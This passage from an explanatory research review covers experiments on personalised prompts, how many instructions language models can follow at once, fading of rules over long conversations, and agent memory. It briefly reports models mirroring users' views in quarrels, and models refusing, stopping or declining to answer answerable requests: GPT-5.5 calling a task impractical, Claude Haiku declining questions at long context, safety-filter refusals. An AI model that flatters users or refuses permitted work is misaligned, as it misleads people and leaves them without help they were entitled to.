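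Jain and colleagues also tested whether models slant political explanations towards the user. Students rated explanations from only two models, with and without access to the students' conversations. On average, the conversations made no significant difference to how closely an explanation matched a student's views. But the match was a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale when the model understood those views very accurately than when it didn't understand them. So a model needs to know something about the user to mirror their politics, but it can side with them in a quarrel while knowing little about them.

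### Shared text and personal text together

Changing one layer at a time can't show whether the layers interfere with each other. In *From Personal to Collective*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) varied both layers, combining a "local memory" about one user with a "global memory" that summarises the habits of many users. The global memory is the same for everybody, so it counts as part of the base prompt here, although it describes typical behaviour and sets no rules.

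Their main experiments train small add-on modules, but an appendix repeats the test using written text with Claude 3.7. The researchers used one prompt to summarise each user's history and another to merge the summaries into a list of 20 points. A final prompt contains the user's summary and the merged list, with an instruction to balance them. The tasks were to categorise news articles, tag films, predict product ratings, and write headlines and academic paper titles. The researchers tested this on the 100 users with the longest histories and compared the model's answers with what those users had chosen or written.

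| Text in the prompt | News (accuracy) | Films (accuracy) | Ratings (average error) | Headlines (word overlap) | Paper titles (word overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 74.4% | 45.7% | 0.304 | 0.159 | 0.508 |
| Shared summary | 75.7% | 50.4% | 0.290 | 0.186 | 0.524 |
| User profile | 79.8% | 55.6% | 0.241 | 0.162 | 0.529 |
| Both | 82.2% | 58.9% | 0.286 | 0.182 | 0.534 |

The combination beat either text alone on news, films and paper titles. On headlines it did slightly worse than the shared summary. On ratings it was clearly worse than the profile, with an average error of 0.286 against 0.241, which contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that global summaries improved results "across all metrics". When the prompt also included a relevant item from the user's history, adding the summary reduced the rating error slightly, from 0.250 to 0.239.

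These four conditions also test whether the layers are separable. If they are, the shared summary should help about as much with a profile as without one. On news, it added 1.3 points without a profile and 2.4 with one. On films, it added 4.7 and 3.3 points. Both pairs are close enough to be consistent with separable layers. On ratings, however, the summary reduced the error by 0.014 without a profile and increased it by 0.045 with one. Perhaps it shifted predictions towards the typical user's taste and away from the individual's. With 100 users and no error bars, the difference could also be noise.

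It's less clear that the summary helps because of the information it contains about other users. When Wang and colleagues gave the model randomly chosen items from past interactions instead of any summary, it scored 75.5% on news and 51.3% on films, about the same as with the shared summary. Part of the summary's benefit may therefore come from showing the model what answers to the task look like. Information about other people should be most useful for users with little history, but Wang and colleagues did not test the written version on such users. In the version with trained modules, the shared component raised news accuracy from 62.0% to 66.7% for the quarter of users with the shortest histories.

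### Causes and benefits

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose which prompt the model received, so if the answers differ by more than chance, the change of prompt is the cause. In a live product, people who turn on personalisation may differ from those who don't and may ask different questions. Jain and colleagues avoided that problem by running the same ten questions with and without each student's profile.

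A profile usually comes with an instruction to use it, so it is harder to tell which of the two mattered. To separate them, Jain and colleagues would also have needed to test a profile without the instruction, and the instruction with an empty profile or someone else's. Length is also hard to control for, because no filler is truly neutral. When Ni added unrelated sentences about topics such as gardening and soup to the misleading note, the error rate fell by 4 to 7 points.

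Text that changes one model's answers may have little effect on another's. The profile that made Gemini 2.5 Pro so agreeable had no clear effect on GPT 5.1. Ni cites a test in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers and under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A company that has tested its two layers on one model would have to repeat the tests when it switches to another.

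These experiments provide even less evidence about whether users are better off. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted refusals, Neumann and colleagues scored negative wording and shifts in rankings, and Wang and colleagues measured how well a model could predict what a person had already done. A film tagger that reproduces someone's old habits may not be useful to them. Sycophancy seems more closely related to harm, but it isn't a measure of harm. A student who has quarrelled with a friend might need to hear that they were in the wrong, or might know it already and want help with an apology. Jain and colleagues used quarrels that weren't the students' own, and did not ask the students which advice they would have preferred or whether it would have helped.

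## Experiments on how many instructions a model can follow at once

A base prompt can contain dozens or hundreds of instructions, and a personalised prompt adds the user's preferences. To find out how many instructions a model can follow at once, researchers give it a simple task such as writing an essay, attach more and more instructions, and check the answer against each one. Their estimates of the limit range from about six instructions to 5,000. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how they count success and what kind of instructions they use.

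### Two ways to count success

Suppose a researcher runs m prompts with n instructions each. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if answer i follows instruction j, and 0 if it doesn't. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, define the two usual measures (under different names) as

per-instruction accuracy = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

perfect-response rate = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

A single failure makes the product 0, so an answer that follows 79 of 80 rules scores 99% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

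If failures are independent, as in the earlier prediction, a model that follows each instruction with probability p has a perfect-response rate of pⁿ:

| Chance of following each instruction | 10 instructions | 80 instructions | 500 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 92% | 61% |
| 99% | 90% | 45% | 0.7% |
| 95% | 60% | 1.7% | Practically 0 |

The company behind the cooking app mostly needs to know how often the model gives the allergen warning when the prompt also contains 30 other rules. Per-instruction accuracy comes closer to measuring this than the perfect-response rate, though neither average measures it directly. The perfect-response rate matters more when one mistake makes the whole answer unusable, for instance if the app can only display a recipe in which every heading and unit is formatted as expected.

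### Hundreds of required words

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 required words. The test, IFScale, uses the 500 words from American companies' annual reports that were hardest for a small model to predict. Every instruction is "Include the exact word" followed by the word. A program then searches the report for that exact word, so "accountable" doesn't count when the required word is "accountability". Each model wrote five reports at each of 50 list lengths.

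With 500 required words, the best model included 68% of them, or about 340. Accuracy declined in three ways as the number of required words grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which both reason at length before answering, were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily from the start. Accuracy for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped steeply with fairly short lists and levelled off at 7% to 15%.

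Overloaded models mostly left words out. With 500 words, Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35 for every one that it included in the wrong form. Models also tended to miss more words from the last third of the list than from the first. This bias was strongest at 150 to 200 words and weakened beyond 300, when the models were missing words throughout the list. If the same happens with other instructions, models would miss more of a user's preferences than of the company's rules when the preferences come after a long base prompt. But the direction of the bias may depend on the model. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an earlier test with up to 20 required words, in which GPT-4 favoured words early in the list and a small Llama 3 model favoured late ones.

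Jaroslawicz and colleagues repeated a request if the model refused, listed the words without writing a report, or wrote something a judge model rated incoherent, so the scores exclude some of the worst failures. But some models made the task harder by writing short reports. With 500 required words, o3's reports were only about 1,500 tokens long, so roughly every third word had to come from the list, and the reports became less coherent. Most other models' reports stayed about as coherent as they were with fewer required words.

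The test soon became too easy. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications, reran it and published the results in May 2026 as *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the original models produced similar curves, with differences of under 3 percentage points for short lists and about 10 at 500 words. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the required words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro started to drop words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000.

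The newer models failed in other ways. With very long lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 occasionally stopped partway and explained that the request was impractical. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some lists because certain word combinations triggered a safety filter, so Arize removed risky words from the vocabulary and retried many requests.

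This is good evidence of rapid progress, since the task was the same and the old models scored about as badly as before. The exact limits are less certain because Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek. Arize also concludes that a prompt with 2,000 instructions will probably work. That goes well beyond what a test of required words can show, as Arize partly concedes in its caveats. It planned to publish a formal paper with its full methods, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

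### Eighty mixed rules

Two months later, Netanel Eliav reported much lower limits in *Prompt Design at Scale*. The models had to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always included: a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. A program checked every rule. Each figure in the table is the perfect-response rate over 160 answers.

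| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

With 80 rules, only four of the 800 answers were perfect, and with 120 or 160 rules none were. Arize's results look better partly because it measured the share of required words included, not the share of perfect answers. When GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 words, it missed about 50 of them, so its perfect-response rate would also have been close to zero. But this can't explain why newer models included all 500 required words, while Sonnet 5 never followed all 80 mixed rules. Arize mostly tested the companies' most capable models and Eliav mostly tested cheaper ones, which may explain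 some of the difference, but the different kinds of rules probably explain more.

A constant failure rate per rule can't explain these results. Sonnet 5 followed all ten rules in 93.8% of its answers, which implies that it followed each rule 99.4% of the time, if failures are independent. At that reliability, 60% of its answers would still have been perfect with 80 rules. But by 40 rules, the implied reliability had already fallen to 96.5%, even though the added rules were of the simpler kind. Either the model was losing track of the rules, or the essay was becoming harder to write.

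The design suggests that the essay became harder to write as rules were added. A length limit conflicts with a growing list of required words, and the fixed number of paragraphs means the model can't add another. For example, if the limit were 200 words and half of the 75 rules about words each required a word, almost one word in five would have to come from the list. Eliav doesn't state the word range or report any check that a single essay could satisfy all the rules. IFScale sets no length limit, so a model can keep writing to include any required words it hasn't used yet.

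Eliav also mentions in a footnote that the collapse by 80 rules remains when only the five fixed rules are counted, so small failure rates multiplied over 80 rules can't be the main cause. Perhaps the models broke one of the five in nearly every answer, most likely the length limit. In the *LIFEBENCH* benchmark, models struggled with length instructions even when given no others, and often wrote far too little. Pass rates for each rule would settle the question. Eliav doesn't report them but has published the raw answers, so others could calculate them.

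### Whether failures multiply

Harada and colleagues took more care to combine compatible instructions. They started with the 25 program-checkable instructions in an earlier benchmark, IFEval, and removed those that were hard to combine or that models rarely followed. They then listed the conflicts among the remaining 15 (all uppercase and all lowercase, for example) and gave models up to ten that could be satisfied together. They used the same 216 writing tasks for every number of instructions. As the number rose from one to ten, the share of instructions GPT-4o followed fell from 94% to 85%, and the share of its responses that followed every instruction fell from 94% to 21%. If failures were independent, about 20% of responses (0.85¹⁰) would follow all ten.

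Because the decline was so regular, Harada and colleagues could predict joint success from the number of instructions alone. They fitted

P(all n instructions followed) = σ(a + bn)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, as before, and a and b are constants estimated for each model. The prediction was off by about 10% for combinations of instructions that were not in the data used for fitting. When they fitted it on up to nine instructions and predicted the result for ten, the average error was 0.03. About 500 samples were enough, so a company could estimate how a model copes with more rules without testing every combination. But going from nine to ten is a short step, and a model trained on the types of instruction in popular tests may do worse on a company's own. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) reports that most models overfit to a small set of such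 instructions and follow new ones less well.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with up to 12 of 36 types of rule. Software rejected combinations that no text could satisfy, which at 12 rules meant about 98% of them. Averaged over all models, per-rule accuracy with k rules was close to

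72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

so each additional rule lowered the chance of following any given rule by about 8%. With eight rules, the models followed each one 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. Failures on different rules were nearly independent. Their average correlation was 0.067, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that two rules always fail together. The highest correlations were between rules that depend on the same feature, such as the number of sentences.

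However, 0.41 to the eighth power is less than 0.1%, far below 5.7%. The average combines strong and weak models, and strong models produce most of the perfect answers. A model that follows each rule 85% of the time would get all eight right in 27% of answers, while one that follows each rule 20% of the time would almost never do so. A company can therefore use the multiplication argument only with its own model's success rates on its own rules.

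In Vasileva's test, GPT-5.5's perfect-response rate fell below 50% at seven rules. The same model included 99% of 5,000 words in Arize's test, so the difference can't be due to the model. Vasileva's rules include avoiding a letter throughout the text, writing a sentence that reads the same backwards and hiding a message. Many are difficult even alone, and the average success rate with a single rule was only about 72%. Seven is therefore a poor estimate of how many ordinary rules a model can follow in a base prompt.

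As the number of rules grew, accuracy fell more for some types of rule than for others. Models always produced the right number of paragraphs when that was the only rule, but averaged 40% over all the tests. Accuracy at including required words was 98% when that was the only rule and averaged 80% over all the tests, and for avoiding a forbidden word the figures were 98% and 90%. Each added rule reduced accuracy on structural rules, such as paragraph counts, by about twice as much as on rules about words, relative to where each started. IFScale contains only one of the more robust types, while Eliav's five fixed rules include some of the fragile ones.

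These results bear on whether a profile weakens the base prompt even when the two don't conflict. Claude Opus 4.7 declined most slowly, keeping 97.7% of its per-rule accuracy with each added rule. If the same rate applied to ordinary rules, adding five user preferences would reduce the model's accuracy on each company rule by about 11%. The reduction is probably smaller for a rule about allergens than for one about hidden messages. Vasileva also didn't divide the rules between a company and a user.

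Vasileva also tried three remedies. Asking the model to plan first made no consistent difference. Asking it to check and revise its answer raised the perfect-response rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Opus 4.7. Generating five answers and counting a success if any of them was perfect raised the rate by at most 22 to 24 points. This is less than half the gain expected from five independent attempts, because a model that fails a combination of rules once tends to fail it again. A company could use this last method only if it had a program that recognised the perfect answer.

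### A unit for measuring instructions

Kutomanov argues that none of these tests can separate a model's limit from the difficulty of the task, because even compatible rules constrain the same text. In Harada and colleagues' programming test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines to 79 characters in 97% of cases when that was the only style rule, but in 2% when it had to follow five others as well. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 99% and 20%. One of the other rules required a licence notice, and long lines in that notice might have caused many of the failures. If so, those failures came from following another rule rather than from overlooking the line-length rule.

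Kutomanov's own test avoids such interactions. The model receives a meaningless string of words and a list of replacement rules, such as changing every "table" to "river". No rule affects another rule's words, so a program can compute the single correct answer and check each replacement separately. Instruction capacity is the largest number of rules at which the model still makes a chosen share of the replacements correctly.

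GPT-4o mini's capacity was 37 to 38 rules at a share of 95%, based on 642,430 replacements in 2,958 requests. It fell to 18 or 19 when the text contained many words that needed replacing. So the load depends on how often a model has to apply its rules as well as on how many there are. An allergen rule that applies to every second recipe may be harder to follow consistently than a rarely needed rule about serving oysters.

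This measure is also an average over single replacements. If 38 rules each applied once and failures were independent, GPT-4o mini would get all of them right only 14% of the time. Kutomanov tested only this model, which is small by current standards. A larger problem is that a capacity for replacement rules can't be converted into a capacity for real instructions. Kutomanov hopes to express the load of any prompt in replacement rules, but hasn't yet shown how many would equal an instruction to be friendly or to name allergens.

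### Checks by programs and by judge models

Programs can count paragraphs but can't tell whether an answer skipped the pep talk. For rules about tone or content, researchers usually ask a judge model, which can introduce large errors. Harada and colleagues scored the same kind of answers both ways, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Instructions | Perfect-response rate, checked by a program | Perfect-response rate, according to the judge |
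|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

The judge makes the models look better and hides most of the decline from five instructions to ten. If failures are independent, the program's result at ten instructions implies that the model broke 14% of them, and the judge's result implies 4%, so the judge would have missed about seven in ten violations. A lenient judge especially inflates the perfect-response rate, because an answer that breaks one rule out of ten counts as perfect if the judge misses that violation.

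These instructions involve counting and exact matching, which language models often do poorly, so a judge may be more reliable on tone. But people also disagree more about tone, and no program can check it. When a program can check part of a rule, a company can leave only the rest to a judge. In the cooking app, a program could search for the word "sesame" before the first step of the recipe, and a judge would only have to decide whether the sentence containing it is a warning.

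### System prompts from real products

Most of the instructions in the experiments described so far were artificial. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used the system prompts of 50 real agents, such as the coding assistant Cursor and the general-purpose agent Manus. Agents are programs in which a model carries out tasks with tools. GPT-4o drafted requests to accompany the system prompts, and human annotators rewrote the requests. The resulting 707 prompts averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 requirements. Code, a judge model or a combination of the two checked the answers.

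The best of the 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, followed 59.8% of the individual requirements. No model met every requirement in more than 27.2% of its responses. Conditional requirements were especially hard, and no model followed more than 41.5% of those that applied. The cooking app's most important rule is conditional, since the warning depends on whether the dish contains an allergen. Models did much better when the prompt included examples of the desired form, so a sample recipe with a warning might help.

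If failures in these prompts were independent, a model that followed 59.8% of 11.9 requirements would produce a perfect answer only 0.2% of the time. The actual rates were over a hundred times higher. Prompts differ in the number and difficulty of their requirements, and a wrong choice of tool can break several at once, so failures concentrate in some answers and leave others perfect. Multiplying success rates works well for Harada and colleagues' short lists, but gives far too low an estimate here.

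For *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 1,645 conversations and a checklist for the last answer in each. In 507 of them, the checklist tests whether the model follows the system prompt. These conversations average 11 turns and 9.8 criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all of its criteria. GPT-5 passed 72.8% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 67.3% and Claude 4 Sonnet 53.8%. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5's score on complex single-message requests from 81.3% to 86.9%, but barely changed how well it followed system prompts.

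GPT-5 averaged 77.9% across the benchmark's three categories, the third of which tests instructions from earlier turns. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 85.0% for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. It's hard to say how these scores relate to ordinary use. The test is harder than everyday requests because He and colleagues kept only conversations in which a model had failed. The judge model, o3-mini, may make it easier. Its verdicts on single criteria agreed only moderately with those of experts, with an F1 score of 0.723, where 1 would mean complete agreement.

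The requirements of an everyday task can depend on each other even when there are few instructions. Surge AI, which supplied the prompts for *AdvancedIF*, describes a restaurant's weekly staff schedule with 18 requirements about languages, days off, religious restrictions on preparing pork and cover for each shift. Many of these requirements matter only in combination, so a model may understand all 18 and still fail to find a schedule that satisfies them.

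Newer models still complete tasks more reliably than they follow rules about how to do them. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on programming tasks. Every model met all the requirements for the finished program more often than it followed all the rules about procedure, and the models followed rules less well as conversations grew longer. A company therefore can't assume from a working result that the model obeyed the base prompt while producing it.

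### Format, placement and the length of the context

In Eliav's experiment, changing the format of the rules did not compensate for having many of them. Eliav wrote the same rules in Markdown (a simple notation for headings and lists), plain text, continuous prose and a table. By 80 rules, the perfect-response rate was at or near zero in all four formats. Markdown did not reliably improve any model's per-instruction accuracy over plain text, and Qwen 35B did 4.8 points worse with Markdown at 160 rules.

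Gemini 3.5 Flash was the exception to these mostly small differences. With 40 rules, its accuracy was 18 points lower when the rules were written as prose than when they were in plain text. With 80 rules, it was 11 points lower with prose and 15 points lower with a table. The affected answers often contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's private check of the rules. Some of the failures are therefore broken outputs, which are weak evidence of how well the model understood its instructions.

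Placement affected even two versions of Qwen differently. With 160 rules in the user's message instead of the system prompt, the 35B version followed 5.1 percentage points more of them and the 27B version 1.8 points fewer. These differences are small compared with the effect of adding rules. A company with a long list would probably gain more from removing unnecessary rules, or from checking some with ordinary software after the model answers, than from reformatting the list.

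A personalised prompt also contains facts, and a memory system can add thousands of tokens of them. Eliav's second experiment tested facts instead of rules. Software generated descriptions of 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, and models answered questions about them from excerpts of about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Up to 64,000 tokens, the models found at least 98% of the facts in every format. Beyond that, format sometimes made a large difference. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 38% of the facts in plain text and 82% to 87% in the other formats. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 did best with plain text, finding 87% of the facts, compared with 67% in Markdown or prose. Plain text also used the fewest tokens. Markdown took 26% more and a table 37% more.

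Eliav also asked about facts that were not in the text, and no model invented an answer in 5,760 attempts. But a model that refused every question would also get a perfect score on this test, and refusals became common. In another test, the question contained a false figure, such as a width of 500,000 kilometres for a star that the text described as 412,000 kilometres wide. The models rarely agreed with the false figure, but Haiku declined to answer 70% of these questions at 64,000 tokens and 90% at 128,000, up from none at 2,000. At 64,000 tokens it could still find almost any fact when asked directly, so it probably had the information to correct the false figures. A user of a personalised assistant might see this as forgetfulness, because the model would claim not to know something that is in its own prompt.

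## Experiments on prompts and conversations that grow

In the tests of long instruction lists, the model gets all its rules before it writes anything. In everyday use, the input keeps growing. Someone might chat with the cooking app for fifty turns, so that the conversation h gets longer while b and u stay the same. The user might also add rules along the way, such as "no onions this week" or "one pan only". Between conversations, the software might add notes to its memory of the user, which makes u longer. An experiment can easily mix these kinds of growth, because a conversation in which the user adds rules also gets longer.

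### Early tests with a few turns

*SysBench* (2024) put rules in the system message and tested whether models followed them over five-turn conversations. Two other early tests, which Kutomanov summarises, let rules accumulate during the conversation. Multi-IF has 4,501 three-turn conversations across eight languages, and adds a new rule at the second turn and another at the third. All 14 models did worse with every turn, and o1-preview's score fell from 87.7% to 70.7%. The models increasingly broke rules they had followed a turn or two earlier.

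In MMMT-IF, a model answers questions about images for up to 20 turns. Between questions it receives rules about the form of its answers, such as the length of a sentence or its first letter, until as many as six apply at once. Averaged over three models, the share of rules followed fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. When the researchers repeated all the rules at the end of the input, the share rose by 22.3 points on average. Because the repetition added no new information, much of the models' difficulty must have been in finding the rules among the earlier messages.

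### Fifty turns with old, new and replaced rules

Neither test can separate the effects of conversation length and the number of rules, because the two grow together. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, varied them separately over 50 turns. They extracted rules from real chatbot conversations and filtered them with judge models. They kept a rule only if it suited most tasks, models usually broke it when nobody asked for it, and judges agreed on whether an answer followed it. The remaining 1,446 rules include "Don't use any pronouns", "Write 2 paragraphs" and a request for Shakespearean English.

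For each of 200 simulated users, a model wrote 50 questions that might come up during that person's day, none of which depended on an earlier answer. Every condition used the same questions and changed only the rules. The score is the perfect-response rate, which is the share of answers that followed every rule in force at that turn. The table shows how many percentage points some of the 11 models lost between the first turn and the fiftieth.

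| Model | One rule throughout | Three rules throughout | One rule, replaced every 10 turns | One rule, with a second and third added 10 turns apart | Random mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 10.5 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 40.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.0 | 33.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 | 13.0 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 4.5 | 16.5 | 9.3 | 40.5 | 16.0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 35.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 | 59.5 | 41.0 |
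| Gemma 3 4B | 54.5 | 62.0 | 44.5 | 93.5 | 48.0 |
| Average of all 11 | 26.1 | 37.5 | 22.7 | 65.4 | 27.2 |

The abstract of *SEQUOR* reports losses of over 40% with several rules and over 9% in the mixture. Those figures fit the results for Gemini, the best model overall, but the averages across models are much worse.

Models follow even a single unchanged rule less well as a conversation grows, and this condition is the closest to a fixed system prompt. For models that write long answers, part of the loss may be an artefact, because the software dropped the oldest text, which could include the rule, when a conversation outgrew the context window. A product would normally keep the system prompt. GPT-oss 120B's conversations in this condition averaged 95,000 tokens and varied widely in length, so some of them probably lost text this way. But GPT-oss also lost 41 points in the mixture, where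 the rules in force were never more than 15 turns old.

The loss of 65 points with added rules overstates the effect of adding them gradually, since the first turn has one rule and the last has three. Judging errors also contribute to the loss. In a check on answers written to follow a rule, the judge wrongly rejected 11.5%. If such errors were independent, a flawless model would pass 88% of turns with one rule and 69% with three. Judging errors probably lower the scores by less than this, because the researchers kept only combinations for which judges had accepted at least one answer on most tasks.

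A fairer comparison is between three rules given at the start and three rules given in stages. Once the third rule had arrived, average accuracy was lower in the staged version, even though two of its three rules were more recent. So models seem to be worse at combining rules from different parts of a conversation than at following a list. A user who adds "one pan only" at turn 20 might do better to restate all the rules together.

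The replacement condition is the most informative about why rules fade. Every ten turns, the user told the model to forget the old rule and follow a new one, and average accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41. A long conversation therefore doesn't stop a model from following a rule it has just read. But the new rule then faded faster. By turn 50, nine turns after the last replacement, the models had lost 22.7 points, nearly as much as they lost in 49 turns with a single rule. Perhaps they imitate their own earlier answers, since by turn 41 there are many written under other rules, but Canaverde and colleagues didn't test this.

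All of these rules were in the user's messages. Developers train models to give system prompts more authority than user messages, so models may follow rules there for longer. The study also tested none of the most capable models of 2026, and its only proprietary model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, is small and cheap.

### One rule in a coding agent's instruction file

Programmers often keep a file of project conventions that a coding agent reads at the start of each session, much like custom instructions for the project. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether the file's structure matters. A rule in the file required Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Without that rule, the agent never added the comment in 1,669 functions, so the rule caused the comment wherever it appeared.

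McMillan varied the length of the file, the position of the rule, the number of files and the presence of a contradictory instruction. The main results come from 1,150 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| What varied | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| File of 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Rule at the top, a quarter down, in the middle, three quarters down or at the bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
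| One, two or four files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Without or with a contradictory instruction | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The data favoured the hypothesis of no effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. For position and the number of files, the study can only rule out effects of more than about six points.

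The agent followed the tested convention about as often in a file of 500 lines, which contains many other conventions, as in a file of 25 lines. This is some evidence against the worry that a growing prompt dilutes each rule. In the tests with up to 160 rules, the added rules all constrained the same short essay, whereas ordinary conventions for a software project restrict each other less. McMillan cautions that some projects have files of 5,000 lines, far outside the tested range.

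The contradictory instruction was in a second file, which the first one imported. It told the agent to keep function bodies clean and put comments only above functions. It may have failed because it was a general point of style, while the tested rule was specific and came with a purpose, an internal code audit. McMillan tried only one wording of each. Both files also belonged to the same project, so the agent had no reason to rank one author above the other, whereas it would have one with instructions from a company and a user.

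The task did change compliance. The agent added the comment to 84.4% of functions when it built a button, 71.3% when it built an analytics page and 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The odds of a comment also fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function in a session. At that rate, an agent that starts with a 75% chance of adding the comment would have a 63% chance ten functions later.

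The decline varied by task and type of code. The odds of compliance fell by about 17% per function on the analytics page, but showed no overall trend when the agent added a login system. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and the agent still added the comment to 55% of the functions after it. For the small reusable parts of the analytics page, compliance fell from 98% early in the session to 14% late in it, but it stayed high for whole pages and layouts. McMillan noticed the decline only while analysing the data, so it needs a separate test.

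Still, the pattern resembles the fading in *SEQUOR*. Kutomanov cites a third case, LongGenBench, in which models had to meet requirements at particular places in one very long answer. They noticeably departed from the instructions after writing about 4,000 tokens. For a company, how much the model has written since it read a rule may be a better sign that it will stop following the rule than the length of the prompt.

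### Memory that accumulates between sessions

With memory, the personalised prompt grows. The software or the model must decide what to keep before anyone knows what later tasks will need. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) opens with this difficulty. Park's Korean summary of the report, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), lists the layers that Anthropic distinguishes: full transcripts, notes that the agent selects, a wiki that links notes by topic, and a short text that the software inserts at the start of every session. Only the inserted text is always in the prompt, and the agent has to look up the rest.

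The report's best-known result comes from the video game Pokémon Red, in which players collect badges. *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that one model kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while another kept nine and won four. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) gives ten files for the second model and adds that it was the newer of the two. An earlier Anthropic comparison, described in the blog post *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*, found a similar contrast. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, two of them near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. Opus 4.6 had ten files and three badges.

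The better agent's smaller memory may not be why it did better. A newer model would probably win more badges with any memory, and a player who is stuck has more chances to take useless notes. Giving both models the same notes would separate the effect of skill from that of memory. The notes also differed in content as well as number. Lorica reports that the better agent saved plans and tested rules, and left out information that it could already see.

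Another Anthropic test compared the same model with and without memory. An agent answered a series of questions by querying a database, with a new session for each question and only its notes carried over. Park reports average rewards of 0.655 without memory and 0.838 with it for Claude Opus 5.5, and 0.644 and 0.833 for Sonnet 5.5. This is good evidence that memory can help, but the setting was favourable because the agent received the correct answer after every question and could check its notes against it. The cooking app seldom gets feedback on whether "dislikes risotto" is true. Park also reports that unverified guesses and outdated records hindered later work.

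Outdated notes can be worse than none. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a test in which facts changed after the agent had stored them. An agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. A version that used the most recent entry when entries conflicted also scored 0.21.

An experiment by Wang and Sun, which Kutomanov cites, suggests one way old entries do harm. A model read a stream of changing values and had to name the latest value of each item. Accuracy fell steadily as outdated values piled up, and text length did not explain the decline. With length held fixed, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two items to under 5% with 46. Even a short memory may therefore confuse a model if it contains "vegetarian", "eats fish now" and "vegetarian again".

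Rules go out of date too. Illingworth told a research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work, and later found that the instruction had excluded useful preprints for months. The tool was working as instructed, so it produced no error that might have exposed the problem.

### What repeated rewriting loses

Many systems keep a memory short by asking a model to rewrite the whole text whenever something new arrives. Small losses add up over repeated rewrites, as they do in long instruction lists. If each rewrite kept 98% of the facts, 36% of the original facts would remain after 50 rewrites. Facts can also change gradually, for instance from "gave up on a risotto because of the stirring" to "dislikes risotto" to "dislikes rice".

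Rewriting a prompt can sometimes remove most of its content at once. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) followed an agent that rewrote its accumulated advice after each task in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications such as email. At step 60, the advice was 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the advice to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the same model achieved with no advice. This single case, with one memory system, shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often. Zhang and colleagues also cite work on a slower loss, in which automatic prompt improvement repeatedly converged on short, generic instructions such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

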